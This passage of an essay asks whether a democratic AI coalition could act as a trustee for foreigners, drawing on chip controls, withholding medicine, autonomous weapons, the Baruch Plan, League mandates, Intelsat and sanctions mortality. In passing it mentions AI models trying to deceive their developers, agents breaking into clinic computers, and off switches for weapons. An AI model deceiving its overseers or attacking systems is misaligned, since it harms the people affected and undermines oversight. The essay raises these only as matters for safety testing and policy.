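Harm is avoidable if the coalition could reach the same legitimate goal in a less damaging way. Suppose it wants to stop China's army from training better targeting systems. If a limit on large clusters of chips would work as well as a ban on all advanced chips, the coalition should choose the limit and let hospitals buy the few they need to read scans. Accidental harm counts too, so developers would have to check whether their agents might break into a clinic's computers with the same care whether the clinic is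 in Chengdu or Ohio.

A coalition that weighs lives equally can still treat countries differently. It could sell chips to Japan and not to China if the reason was what each government would do with them. But it could not count a death in Chengdu as a smaller loss than a death in Osaka. It would also have to look for harm to outsiders, because officials who add up the benefits to members but have no figures for that harm are in effect giving outsiders a weight of zero.

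The ban on private profit would still let AI companies earn a return, as a trustee may take an agreed fee. But it would bar anyone who gains from a restriction from deciding whether to impose it. The coalition could also tax any extra profits from restrictions on Chinese competitors and spend the money on all beneficiaries, including those in China. It would be hard to tell, though, how much of a company's earnings came from restrictions on its rivals and how much from better models.

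People should have a hearing because they know things about their own lives that a distant trustee does not. *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2015) goes further and argues that even generous schemes, such as global taxes to help the poor, treat people as objects if those people have no say. A hearing for a rival population could easily mislead the trustee, though. A Chinese doctor might please her government by telling an American panel that chip controls were killing her patients, but might go to prison for saying that the controls were justified. The panel would therefore hear mostly complaints, and would need anonymous evidence, emigrants' testimony and independent health data to correct for this. It could at least publish its reasons in Chinese and Persian, and show any secret evidence to a reviewer who did not work for the coalition.

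That reviewer matters because good intentions are hard to check from outside. In the same article, Benvenisti responds to critics who point out that empires also called themselves trustees, writing that "We should not trust our trustees". In his view, people speak of trust when they cannot verify what someone else will do, so the word should make them suspicious, and the trustee should have to prove that it is serving them. An AI coalition would therefore need a reviewer like the guardian who can take the uncle to court, with the power to see the coalition's records and reverse its decisions.

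The duty to hand over power depends on why the coalition held it. If it did so because other developers could not yet run dangerous models safely, its exclusive hold should end when they could. If it did so because China's rulers might use AI to make repression permanent, the hold should end when reliable safeguards existed. A family trust can end on a known date, such as a grandchild's eighteenth birthday, but nobody can predict when a government will reform. The coalition would therefore have to name its reason in advance and let somebody else judge whether it still applied, since a coalition that enjoyed its lead would have a motive to keep finding new dangers. For instance, each restriction might lapse after two years unless an independent body renewed it.

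### Helping people without arming their government

A coalition might accept all six duties and still say that it cannot help people in Chengdu without helping the Chinese army. That is true of some benefits more than others:

| Benefit | How it could reach people | What their government could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finished medicines | Through hospitals and pharmacies | Savings on health care, and a say in who gets treatment |
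| A method for making a medicine | Local factories could make it cheaply | In some cases, knowledge that is useful for weapons |
| Software fixes | Through ordinary updates | Safer military and police computers |
| Safety research | Fewer accidents with AI | AI that carries out orders more reliably |
| Use of a frontier model online | Tutoring, translation and medical advice | Help with hacking or surveillance, unless the provider blocks it |
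| Advanced chips | Only as far as the government allows | Computing power for any purpose |

A coalition can share software fixes with people in rival states without sharing the AI that helped produce them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more flaws in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. A woman in Tehran who used Firefox could get those fixes without access to the model, and they would make it harder for her own government to break into her computer.

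The coalition's spies might prefer to leave some software flaws unfixed, since a flaw that lets them into a Chinese ministry may also let them into the Chinese army's computers. But if hospitals run the same software, criminals can use the same flaw to attack them and harm patients. A trustee could keep a flaw secret only if the value of the intelligence outweighed the danger to everyone who used the software, wherever they lived.

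Anthropic supports talks on AI safety with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. A trustee would have less reason to wait for that lead. A method that keeps a Chinese model under its developers' control also protects people in Ohio, so sharing it might benefit the coalition overall. If so, even Benvenisti's minimal duties would require the coalition to share it. However, some methods that make models safer also make them more obedient, and an autocrat could use an obedient model to run the drones that Amodei fears. The coalition could, for example, publish a test for whether a model is trying to deceive its developers but withhold a technique for making it follow every order.

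If the coalition supplies free medicine, the rival government can spend what it saves on drones. Article 23 addresses this danger by allowing a state to refuse if the enemy would gain a definite advantage. But almost anything that helps a population, including food, saves its government some money. If any saving were enough to justify refusal, the coalition would owe people in rival states almost nothing. A better test would be how much the government would save and whether it would spend the money on weapons.

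Governments can also refuse help. If Beijing blocked a free AI medical adviser because it was foreign, the coalition would have done much of its duty by offering the adviser. The coalition could still publish medical findings, which are harder to block.

### Withholding a medicine as leverage

Suppose AI in coalition countries discovers a cheap way to make a drug that prevents strokes. A rival government has been letting hackers attack hospitals in those countries. The coalition decides to withhold the method from the rival state until its government stops the attacks.

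Invented numbers show what impartiality would require here. Because the attacks end sooner, the policy saves members 2 million life-years, where a life-year is one extra year of life for one person. It costs the rival population 5 million life-years, because people go without the drug. Let *w* be the weight the coalition gives to a life-year in the rival state, compared with one among its members. The policy passes if

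2 − 5*w* > 0

so *w* must be less than 0.4. An official who defends the policy on these figures alone must think that five years of life in the rival state matter less than two at home. For an impartial trustee *w* is 1, and the policy does 3 million life-years more harm than good.

The official might answer that the pressure also helps the rival population. Perhaps their government would stop jailing doctors who report outbreaks, and epidemics would then kill fewer people. If this gives the rival population *x* million life-years, the policy passes if

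2 + *w*(*x* − 5) > 0

With equal weights, *x* must be more than 3. Both sides could agree that everyone counts equally and still disagree about the policy.

Suppose they also agree that the reform would save 10 million life-years, but disagree about how likely the pressure is to bring it about. The policy passes only if that chance is more than 30%. Coalition officials put it at 40%, which makes *x* 4 million, so the policy passes. Doctors in the rival state put it at 20%, which makes *x* 2 million, so it fails. Whether people get the drug now depends on whose estimate is used.

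The coalition is a poor judge of *x*, because its members gain 2 million life-years if it convinces itself that *x* is high. The rival government would probably say that *x* is zero, since otherwise it would be admitting that it mistreats its people. The people affected know most about their own lives, but they cannot speak freely. It would be better for someone independent of both governments to decide, perhaps starting with what researchers know about deaths under past sanctions. If the coalition has to prove its case, as Benvenisti suggests, doubt counts against it, so evidence that *x* is somewhere between 1 million and 6 million would not be enough, and the coalition would have to release the method.

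Supporters of the coalition will worry that an outside judge would be slow, careless with secrets or too friendly to Beijing. They could ask to withhold the method immediately, with the judge ruling within, say, 90 days. But even an honest judge can be wrong. If the judge put *x* at 2 million when it was really 4 million, members would lose 2 million life-years for nothing, and the rival population would gain only 1 million. Anyone who wants trusteeship has to accept the risk of such mistakes, as people do with courts.

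Even equal weights may not protect the rival population enough. If *x* is 4 million, the policy passes, yet the rival population loses 1 million life-years while members gain 2 million. The harm is also part of how the policy works, because the coalition relies on people's need for the drug to put pressure on their government. On Fox-Decent and Criddle's principles, this seems to use people merely as a means unless they themselves gain overall, which would require *x* to be more than 5 million. Refusing to sell chips to an army is different, because the refusal would work just as well if no civilian suffered.

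Benvenisti's minimal duties would leave the coalition much freer to withhold the method. Because members would lose 2 million life-years if the method were shared, the coalition could hear the rival population's objections and still refuse, unless that population's loss of 5 million life-years was bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

### Protections that stop at the border

We can test a proposal from Amodei's June 2026 essay in the same way. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States but allow them for defence against foreign adversaries, and he gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example.

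Yao and Guo, of Fudan University, object that the danger from such weapons crosses national borders. They argue that Amodei would apply the limit everywhere if his main concern were long-term human safety, and that he instead turns AI safety into a matter of American domestic security. They would presumably say the same of his proposal on personal data, which protects only Americans.

The best defence of the weapons rule is that it depends on the situation and not on whose lives matter more. Police at home can usually surround a suspect, wait and make an arrest, and a court can then hear the case. Ukrainian soldiers cannot arrest an invading army. If they gave up autonomous weapons and Russia did not, the main victims might be Ukrainians, who are also foreigners to Americans. The ban at home is also meant to stop a leader from using such weapons to seize power when soldiers would refuse to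 help. That danger is much smaller when an army is facing an invader.

Amodei could also reply to Yao and Guo that he does not limit the oversight he wants for autonomous weapons to those used at home. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight.

This defence succeeds for Ukraine, but it supports a different rule from the one in the essay. If the situation is what matters, no government should use fully autonomous weapons to police anybody, and every government may use them against an armed attack when nothing less harmful would work. That rule would also protect foreigners. Suppose American troops occupied a foreign city and had to control a protest. The protesters would be in the same position as protesters in Ohio, and the occupiers would have the duties of a police force. Amodei's ban would not protect these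 protesters, because it applies only to domestic use. It also would not prevent the United States from using autonomous weapons in a war it had started, although his Ukraine example justifies only defence.

An impartial trustee would therefore adopt the broader rule. Governments would still argue over what counted as an armed attack, but the rule would at least give a person in Tehran the same formal protection as a person in Ohio. To use that protection, she would also need access to whoever held the off switch. Amodei suggests that a legal panel or the judiciary hold it, but does not say whether a foreigner could ask either to stop an attack.

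## What earlier trusteeships by democratic powers did

Democratic governments have claimed to hold power in trust for other people. After the First World War, Britain, France and several other countries made this claim about territories taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire, and in 1945 the United States made it about the atomic bomb. Some researchers want to copy Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, for AI, though it was closer to a jointly owned business than to a trust. We can compare all three by what the holders promised, who supervised them, what happened to outsiders and how the arrangement ended.

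### The bomb as a "sacred trust"

On 9 August 1945, the day an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki, President Harry Truman told Americans by radio, "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force". He said that the United States, Britain and Canada would keep the secret of making the bomb until there was a way to control it (*Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference*, 1945).

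Truman returned to the theme that October in *President Truman's Address on Foreign Policy at the Navy Day Celebration* (1945), which he gave in New York's Central Park before reviewing 47 warships on the Hudson. Time reported that he called American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust" and said that thoughtful people everywhere knew the United States would not violate it, because Americans loved peace. He offered the country's character as the guarantee and named nobody who could check it.

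In November the three governments made more definite promises in a joint declaration, which Truman read out at *The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration* (1945). They accepted that no single nation could have a monopoly of such weapons. They held "the whole civilized world" responsible for making sure that the discovery benefited mankind, and asked for a United Nations commission to propose controls. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same, but would share industrial methods only once there were enforceable safeguards, because much of what a country needs for atomic power also helps it make bombs. Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) concludes that political bargains, rather than secrecy, had to keep the two uses separate.

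But the safeguards had to be "acceptable to all nations", including the three that already had the knowledge, so any of those three could put off sharing it by finding the safeguards inadequate.

Britain lost access first, although it was one of the three. British scientists had worked on the bomb in America, and in 1944 Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill that full cooperation should continue after the war. In a message to Congress (Truman Library, 1945), Truman asked for a law to control atomic energy and warned of what it could do in "ignorant or evil hands". The McMahon Act, which he signed in August 1946, barred Americans from giving atomic secrets to any foreign government, including Britain's. Most members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreements.

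Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Under another wartime agreement, neither Britain nor the United States was to use the bomb without the other's consent, but Britain gave up its right to be asked in 1948 as part of a deal for limited cooperation. Congress restored close cooperation only in 1958, when Britain already had a hydrogen bomb. A promise between leaders had given Britain little protection from Congress, which had not made it. Allies had a similar surprise in June 2026, when an American order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

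### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime research, expected the country's lead in atomic weapons to last three or four years at most. They wanted international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces their ideas into the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped. OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, explains that the report relied less on inspections than on an international body of scientists and administrators, which would have a worldwide monopoly on dangerous atomic work.

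The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN commission that June. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It would spread those plants around the world, and only it could research atomic explosives. Cheating would be easier to spot because anyone else doing dangerous work would be breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the system was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment.

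This offer went much further than Amodei's coalition would. The only country with the bomb was offering to give it up and to put its own plants, along with everyone else's, under the control of an international body. Amodei wants the coalition to share benefits and admit new members, but it would keep its military superiority.

The Soviet Union objected to the order of events because it would have had to open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs and could decide that the controls were not yet good enough. It also expected to lose votes on punishment, since most UN members were then friendlier to Washington. Some other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

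Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he argued that controls made no sense without a ban to enforce. He called the authority Baruch had proposed a sort of "international trust", meaning a cartel run by American business.

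Each side's proposal put the greater risk on the other. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, Stalin could have gone on building his in secret. The Americans could have learned where Soviet plants were and kept their bombs anyway if the Soviet Union had opened its territory first. Baruch's stages were meant to build confidence gradually, but the risk remained uneven because the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage.

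The UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Better terms might not have saved it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's archive, notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, but he also thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. While Baruch was negotiating, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. According to declassified American figures, its stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949.

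The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The United States had not used the bomb against anyone since Nagasaki, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. This is the best evidence for Truman's claim, and it carries weight because, as far as we know, nobody could have retaliated in kind. But his government had few bombs for most of that time and faced a large Soviet army in Europe, so we can't tell how much of its restraint came from principle.

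For four years the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not, yet Stalin did not accept American terms and worked harder to catch up. This gives some reason to doubt that a long lead in AI would persuade adversaries to accept a bargain. Supporters of the coalition could answer that Baruch offered Stalin little except safety, whereas the coalition could offer a rival cures and economic growth from AI. But a ruler who believes that AI will decide who survives may still want his own more than a share of the coalition's.

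### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promises

By 1964 Britain, France and China had joined the United States and the Soviet Union in testing nuclear bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, treats these five as nuclear-weapon states. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections of their civilian plants. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

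The countries with the technology have partly kept the promise in Article IV. Many countries have received help with cancer treatment, farming and power stations, and South Korea learned enough from foreign suppliers to sell reactors abroad. But suppliers tightened their rules after 1974, when India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Members of the treaty complained that suppliers, as a group, were now deciding how far members could use their right to peaceful nuclear energy. In 2008 the same suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, although it had never joined the treaty. India could then get trade that was meant to reward countries for giving up nuclear weapons, while keeping its own.

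They did worse on Article VI, which commits them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect and about 70,000 in 1986. It now has about 12,000, but most of the reduction came after the end of the Cold War made so many weapons seem pointless. The nuclear powers are all modernising their arsenals, and China is enlarging its own.

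Other members have not found a way to enforce the article either. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage, but in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for new commitments, including a ban on nuclear tests. The US Senate rejected the test ban four years later. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued Britain and other nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. The judges of the International Court of Justice split eight to eight in the case against Britain, and in 2016 the court dismissed it on its president's casting vote, on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began.

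Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which only countries with regulation certified by an international agency could import the best chips. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies. With so few suppliers, the treaty would be easier to enforce against outsiders. But if those suppliers broke their own promises, a country like Nigeria would have even fewer alternatives than it has for reactors. In the nuclear treaty, the states without weapons at least agreed to a written duty, though they would probably have done better to attach a date and a penalty to it.

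### Mandates and trust territories

Truman's phrase had appeared earlier in Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, adopted in 1919, which said that the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" formed "a sacred trust of civilisation". The article applied to Germany's colonies and much of the defeated Ottoman Empire. The victors would govern these places as mandates under the League's supervision instead of annexing them outright.

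The League of Nations Covenant provisionally recognised former Ottoman lands such as Syria and Iraq as independent, subject to help from a mandatory power, and said that their people's wishes must be a principal consideration in choosing that power. By contrast, it let South Africa run South West Africa, now Namibia, as part of its own territory. In 1919 an American commission found that most Syrians it heard from did not want France as the mandatory power. France took the mandate anyway, after defeating a Syrian army in 1920.

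The mandatory powers had to report to the League every year. A commission of experts, most of them from countries with colonies, read the reports and questioned officials. Inhabitants of the mandated territories could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about, which could add its own comments. In 1926 the commission asked whether it could hear petitioners in person. The mandatory governments objected, and the League's Council refused.

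After 1945, the United Nations improved on the League of Nations mandates with a trusteeship system that aimed at self-government or independence. Its Trusteeship Council, split equally between countries that ran trust territories and countries that did not, could hear petitioners and send missions to the territories. All the remaining mandates except South West Africa either became trust territories or moved towards independence.

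The legal scholar Antony Anghie argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that the mandates continued colonial rule in a new form. Supervisors collected detailed information about the people and their economies, and treated development as a matter of labour and exports that should serve the wider world. Independence left many of these countries formally sovereign but economically dependent on the powers that had ruled them. In his view, the problem lay in the whole system rather than in a few bad trustees, because it assumed that Europeans would judge when other peoples were ready for independence.

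Australia, Britain and New Zealand held Nauru, a small Pacific island rich in phosphate for fertiliser, first as a mandate and then as a trust territory. They supplied its phosphate to their own farmers below world prices, using the islanders' property to benefit their own citizens. Mining had stripped about a third of the island by the time it became independent in 1968. Nauru could take one of its trustees to court only after the trusteeship ended. It sued Australia, which agreed in 1993 to pay A$107 million.

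But supervision sometimes made a difference. The historian Susan Pedersen argues in *The Guardians* (2015) that the League made the powers defend their rule in public, which slowly weakened the case for it, though it did not make them govern mandates more kindly than colonies. After French forces shelled Damascus in 1925, the League's mandates commission held a special session and criticised France's account of events, but France stayed in Syria for another twenty years. In 1946 South Africa asked the UN to let it annex South West Africa, and the General Assembly refused. In French Togoland, the UN supervised an election in 1958 in which a party that wanted independence defeated the government that France preferred, and Togo became independent two years later.

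It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without trusteeship. In 1954 a UN mission suggested that Tanganyika, which Britain held in trust, could be independent within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable, yet Tanganyika became independent in 1961. But neighbouring Uganda, which was never a trust territory, became independent in 1962. By then nationalist movements and the cost of empire were pushing Britain out of both.

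### The case South Africa would not obey

South West Africa shows what happened when a mandatory power simply refused to be supervised. South Africa held elections, but allowed hardly any black people to vote in them. After the League dissolved, it stopped reporting and extended apartheid to the territory. The International Court of Justice considered the matter several times:

| Year | What the court decided | What happened next |
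|---|---|---|
| 1950 | The mandate still existed, and South Africa had to accept UN supervision | South Africa ignored the opinion, which was only advisory |
| 1966 | Ethiopia and Liberia, which had sued over apartheid, had no legal right of their own to enforce these duties | The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over |
| 1971 | South Africa was in the territory illegally and had to leave | It stayed for another 19 years |

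The International Court of Justice's 1966 judgment on South West Africa matters most for trusteeship. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The court held that South Africa owed its duties to the League of Nations as a body, so individual members could not sue to enforce them. Because the League no longer existed, nobody could bring the case. The court did not find that South Africa had treated the territory's people well.

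Namibia became independent in 1990, after a long guerrilla war, an agreement between South Africa, Angola and Cuba, and a UN-supervised election. The court's opinions helped to isolate South Africa and gave the independence movement a strong legal argument, but they couldn't make South Africa leave. A body that reviewed an AI coalition could face the same difficulty. If it ruled that the coalition must share a medicine and Washington refused, the body would need governments, companies or voters willing to penalize Washington for refusing.

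### The last trust territory

In 1947 the United States became trustee of former Japanese islands in the Pacific, including the Marshall Islands. They were a "strategic" trust territory, which meant that the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, supervised them instead of the General Assembly. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, all but two of them after it became trustee.

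In March 1954 fallout from one of these tests made people on nearby atolls ill. The Marshallese petitioned the UN to stop the tests or, if that was impossible, to make them safer. The Trusteeship Council heard the petition and asked the United States to take precautions, but let the tests continue. So a body outside the trustee's government had to consider the islanders' complaint, a protection that people in Chengdu would lack under Amodei's plan. But the Council was unable or unwilling to overrule a great power on a weapon that power thought vital.

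Palauans voted on how their trusteeship, the last to end, would be replaced, but the United States, as trustee, had a large say in their options. Palau's constitution restricted nuclear weapons, while the United States wanted military access to the islands. In repeated votes, majorities backed an agreement with Washington but fell short of the 75% that the constitution required. Palauans eventually amended the constitution so that a simple majority was enough, and approved the agreement in 1993. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, and the Security Council formally ended the trusteeship that November.

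### Intelsat

Intelsat is a more encouraging example. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar examine it in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. It chose to work with other countries, mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in poorer countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that served only rich countries. It left the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations because it wanted votes to be proportional to use and expected them to demand one vote per country.

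The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements for a communications satellite system in 1964. Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and, under the rules, would keep at least 50.5% however many countries joined.

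It still couldn't decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5% of the total, nearly a third of the votes everyone else held. If members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5%, which was what Canada, Australia and Japan held between them. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

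The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system, and in return the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, which it did. Under those agreements, opened for signature in 1971, the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes, and COMSAT gradually lost its role as manager. Each country had one vote in a new assembly, but in the bodies that ran the business, members' votes still depended on how much they used the system. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, could join.

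The Soviet Union could also have joined Intelsat, but it made few international calls and so would have had few votes. In 1971 it set up Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote. Intersputnik remained small, while many developing countries joined Intelsat. Most governments evidently valued a working network more than an equal vote. The same preference may help explain why a country like Kazakhstan wants American chips as well as a founding seat in Beijing's organisation.

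The United States kept some of its advantages, though. When France and Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in the 1970s, Washington agreed only on the condition that they not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. This encouraged Europe to develop its own rocket, Ariane. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later reduced Intelsat's importance, and its members turned it into a private company in 2001. Poorer countries lost some protection as a result, because Intelsat's rules had kept it from charging them more than it charged rich ones.

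MacAskill and Hadshar think an AI project could copy the weighted votes and the early, temporary agreement. A few founding countries might have full access to the technology while others had less, and Forethought suggests sharing benefits with non-members so that they don't become overwhelmingly weaker. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim that such a project is desirable. They accept that AI matters much more militarily than satellites did, which would make governments less willing to share it. But Taiwan and the Netherlands would have bargaining power, because the United States depends on them for AI chips and chipmaking machines, while it needed no ally's technology to build satellites.

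A later proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, draws heavily on Intelsat. It would give the project a monopoly on developing AGI and try to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The United States would have 52% of the votes. This would protect members better than a purely American project, provided that important decisions also needed other countries' votes. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead argues that it would be more inclusive and practical to let companies develop AGI with shareholders from many countries. A nurse in Lagos could then own part of an AI company even if her government had not joined a project, but she would need money to invest, and a few shares would give her little say.

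### When holders let go

When the United States set up Intelsat, it wanted a quick agreement and needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and accept ground stations. In return it promised to hold later negotiations, in which it lost its majority. In 1946 it wanted one large concession from the Soviet Union, which was to forgo nuclear weapons, and Stalin refused. Outsiders who want a share of control over AI will therefore probably get the best terms by negotiating while the coalition still needs their factories, markets or minerals.

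Expectations about how long a lead would last also mattered. Everyone in the Intelsat negotiations thought that America's technological lead would shrink, so the United States gave up less by promising to renegotiate later than if it had expected to stay ahead. Bush and Conant also expected the atomic lead to be short, and gave this as a reason to share control. Many supporters of the AI coalition expect the opposite, because AI may help its developers build better AI. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. A coalition that believed its lead would last would have less reason to promise to end it, even though outsiders would have more reason to demand that promise.

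Holders conceded least when they thought their security was at stake. The United States shared satellite technology with other members but cut Britain off from atomic secrets, and it kept testing nuclear bombs in a territory it held in trust. The nuclear powers have helped other countries with medicine and electricity far more readily than they have disarmed. Supporters of the coalition describe AI as a source of both economic and military power, so a coalition might share AI's medical discoveries fairly freely and still refuse to give up control of its most capable systems.

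We cannot infer from three cases how often democracies keep such promises. The cases are famous examples that people already compare with AI, rather than a random sample, and the United States was central to two of them, both during the Cold War. None involves an autocracy with a monopoly on a comparable weapon, so we cannot learn from them whether Stalin would have behaved worse with the bomb than Truman did, though many people would reasonably expect it. Japan was hardly a democracy by the 1930s and held a League of Nations mandate in the Pacific, but that comparison is too small to settle the matter.

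Even a few cases can disprove a general rule. Intelsat shows that a leading democracy can keep a promise to renegotiate its control, even if it loses its majority as a result. Nauru and the Marshall Islands show that democracies can also harm people whose welfare they have formally accepted as a trust, even under international supervision. Someone in Lagos or Chengdu would therefore have good reason to ask an AI coalition for a written duty, a date when its control would end or come up for renewal, and a court that she or her representatives could use before then.

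## How democracies have treated people outside their borders

Studies of wars, sanctions and aid programmes cover many more cases than the few famous trusteeships, so they are a better test of whether elections, courts and a free press make a state safe for people who cannot vote in it. The case for the coalition also depends on how democracies compare with autocracies, but researchers have measured the conduct of autocracies less often.

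### War

Established democracies have almost never gone to war with one another, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. In "Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace" (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that an overlooked cause would have to be 47 times as common in pairs of democracies as in other pairs of states to explain the pattern away. The pattern is therefore very robust, but the calculation does not rule out such a cause. One candidate is that most democracies after 1945 were American allies and shared an enemy.

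Democracies rarely fight one another, but they have often fought autocracies, and researchers disagree about whether they are more peaceful than other states overall. Michael Doyle, who revived interest in the subject in 1983, thought the same principles explained both patterns. In his view, democracies trust governments that rest on their people's consent and suspect those that do not. People in Nigeria could therefore expect peace with a democratic coalition as long as its members regarded Nigeria as a democracy, but people in China and Iran would have no such assurance.

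Many of these studies count only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so they leave out covert operations. In 1953 the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had come to power through parliament. A year later the CIA helped remove Guatemala's elected president. American voters could not object to operations they did not know about. AI that can break into foreign computers would give governments more ways to act in secret.

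In wartime, democracies have sometimes attacked civilians on purpose. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons governments do this. Some are desperate to limit their own losses and force the enemy to give up, while others want to annex territory and see the people living there as a threat. His example of desperation is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve the country. By most estimates it killed several hundred thousand civilians, and Britain kept it up for months after the fighting stopped.

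In a later book, *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes concluded that democracies were no more restrained than other states, and in long wars of attrition were more likely to target civilians. He thought elections could be part of the reason, because voters who hate losing their own soldiers push leaders towards bombing or blockade. But there have been few such wars, and Britain and the United States account for many of the democratic cases. Both had powerful navies and air forces, so it is hard to separate the effect of democracy from the effect of being able to bomb or blockade.

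Democracies compare much better on Downes's other reason why states target civilians, which is conquest. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan killed millions of civilians in lands they meant to keep, far more than the Allies killed by bombing and blockade. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine in the present war. Anyone who fears invasion therefore has good reason to prefer a democratic neighbour.

Democracies have also become more careful about harming civilians, but Downes would expect that restraint to fail when a country's survival is threatened. Kinsella (2008), in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, a review of Downes's book and another, quotes the American general David McKiernan, who said of Afghanistan that even one civilian casualty was too many. The war in Afghanistan did not threaten America's survival, but some supporters of the coalition think the contest over advanced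 AI could.

### Sanctions

The coalition's main tool would be withholding technology, so economic pressure is more relevant to it than war. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, in periods with and without American, European or UN sanctions. It estimated that sanctions the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a plausible range of 368,000 to 761,000. The central estimate is about five times the number of people who died in battle each year, and 3.6% of all deaths in the countries under sanctions. From 1971 to 2021, about half of the estimated deaths from sanctions were of children under five.

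Governments impose sanctions on countries already in trouble, so the sanctions may not be what causes the deaths that follow. If a dictator ruins his economy and the United States then imposes sanctions, children may die because of the dictator rather than the sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to account for this by giving more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled sanctioned ones, and by checking whether deaths had already been rising before sanctions began. They found no clear earlier rise. Infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years of economic sanctions and more than 10% higher after seven years or more.

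Rodríguez and colleagues also used votes in the UN General Assembly. The United States is less likely to sanction governments that vote as it does, and the votes themselves do not affect people's health. If countries that vote against the United States have more sanctions and more deaths, the sanctions may therefore explain the deaths. But a government that opposes Washington may also manage its economy badly. The researchers acknowledge this, and report that their estimates usually stayed significant when they controlled for economic policy. This method supports an effect on babies more consistently than one on adults, whose deaths are also in the total.

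There are other reasons for caution. Many poor countries do not register every death, so the UN estimates their mortality from surveys and censuses. Rodríguez also owns a consultancy that works on Venezuela, a country under American sanctions, and has been an expert witness in lawsuits involving that country. Broad sanctions probably kill many people, but the exact number is much less certain.

Economic sanctions were associated with higher mortality in at least six of the seven age groups, but arms embargoes were in only two. If the coalition only kept advanced chips from foreign armies, its policy would be closer to an arms embargo. But if hospitals, farms and banks came to depend on AI, the same controls would start to resemble economic sanctions. A ban on military uses would then be much safer for people in Tehran than a ban on all uses.

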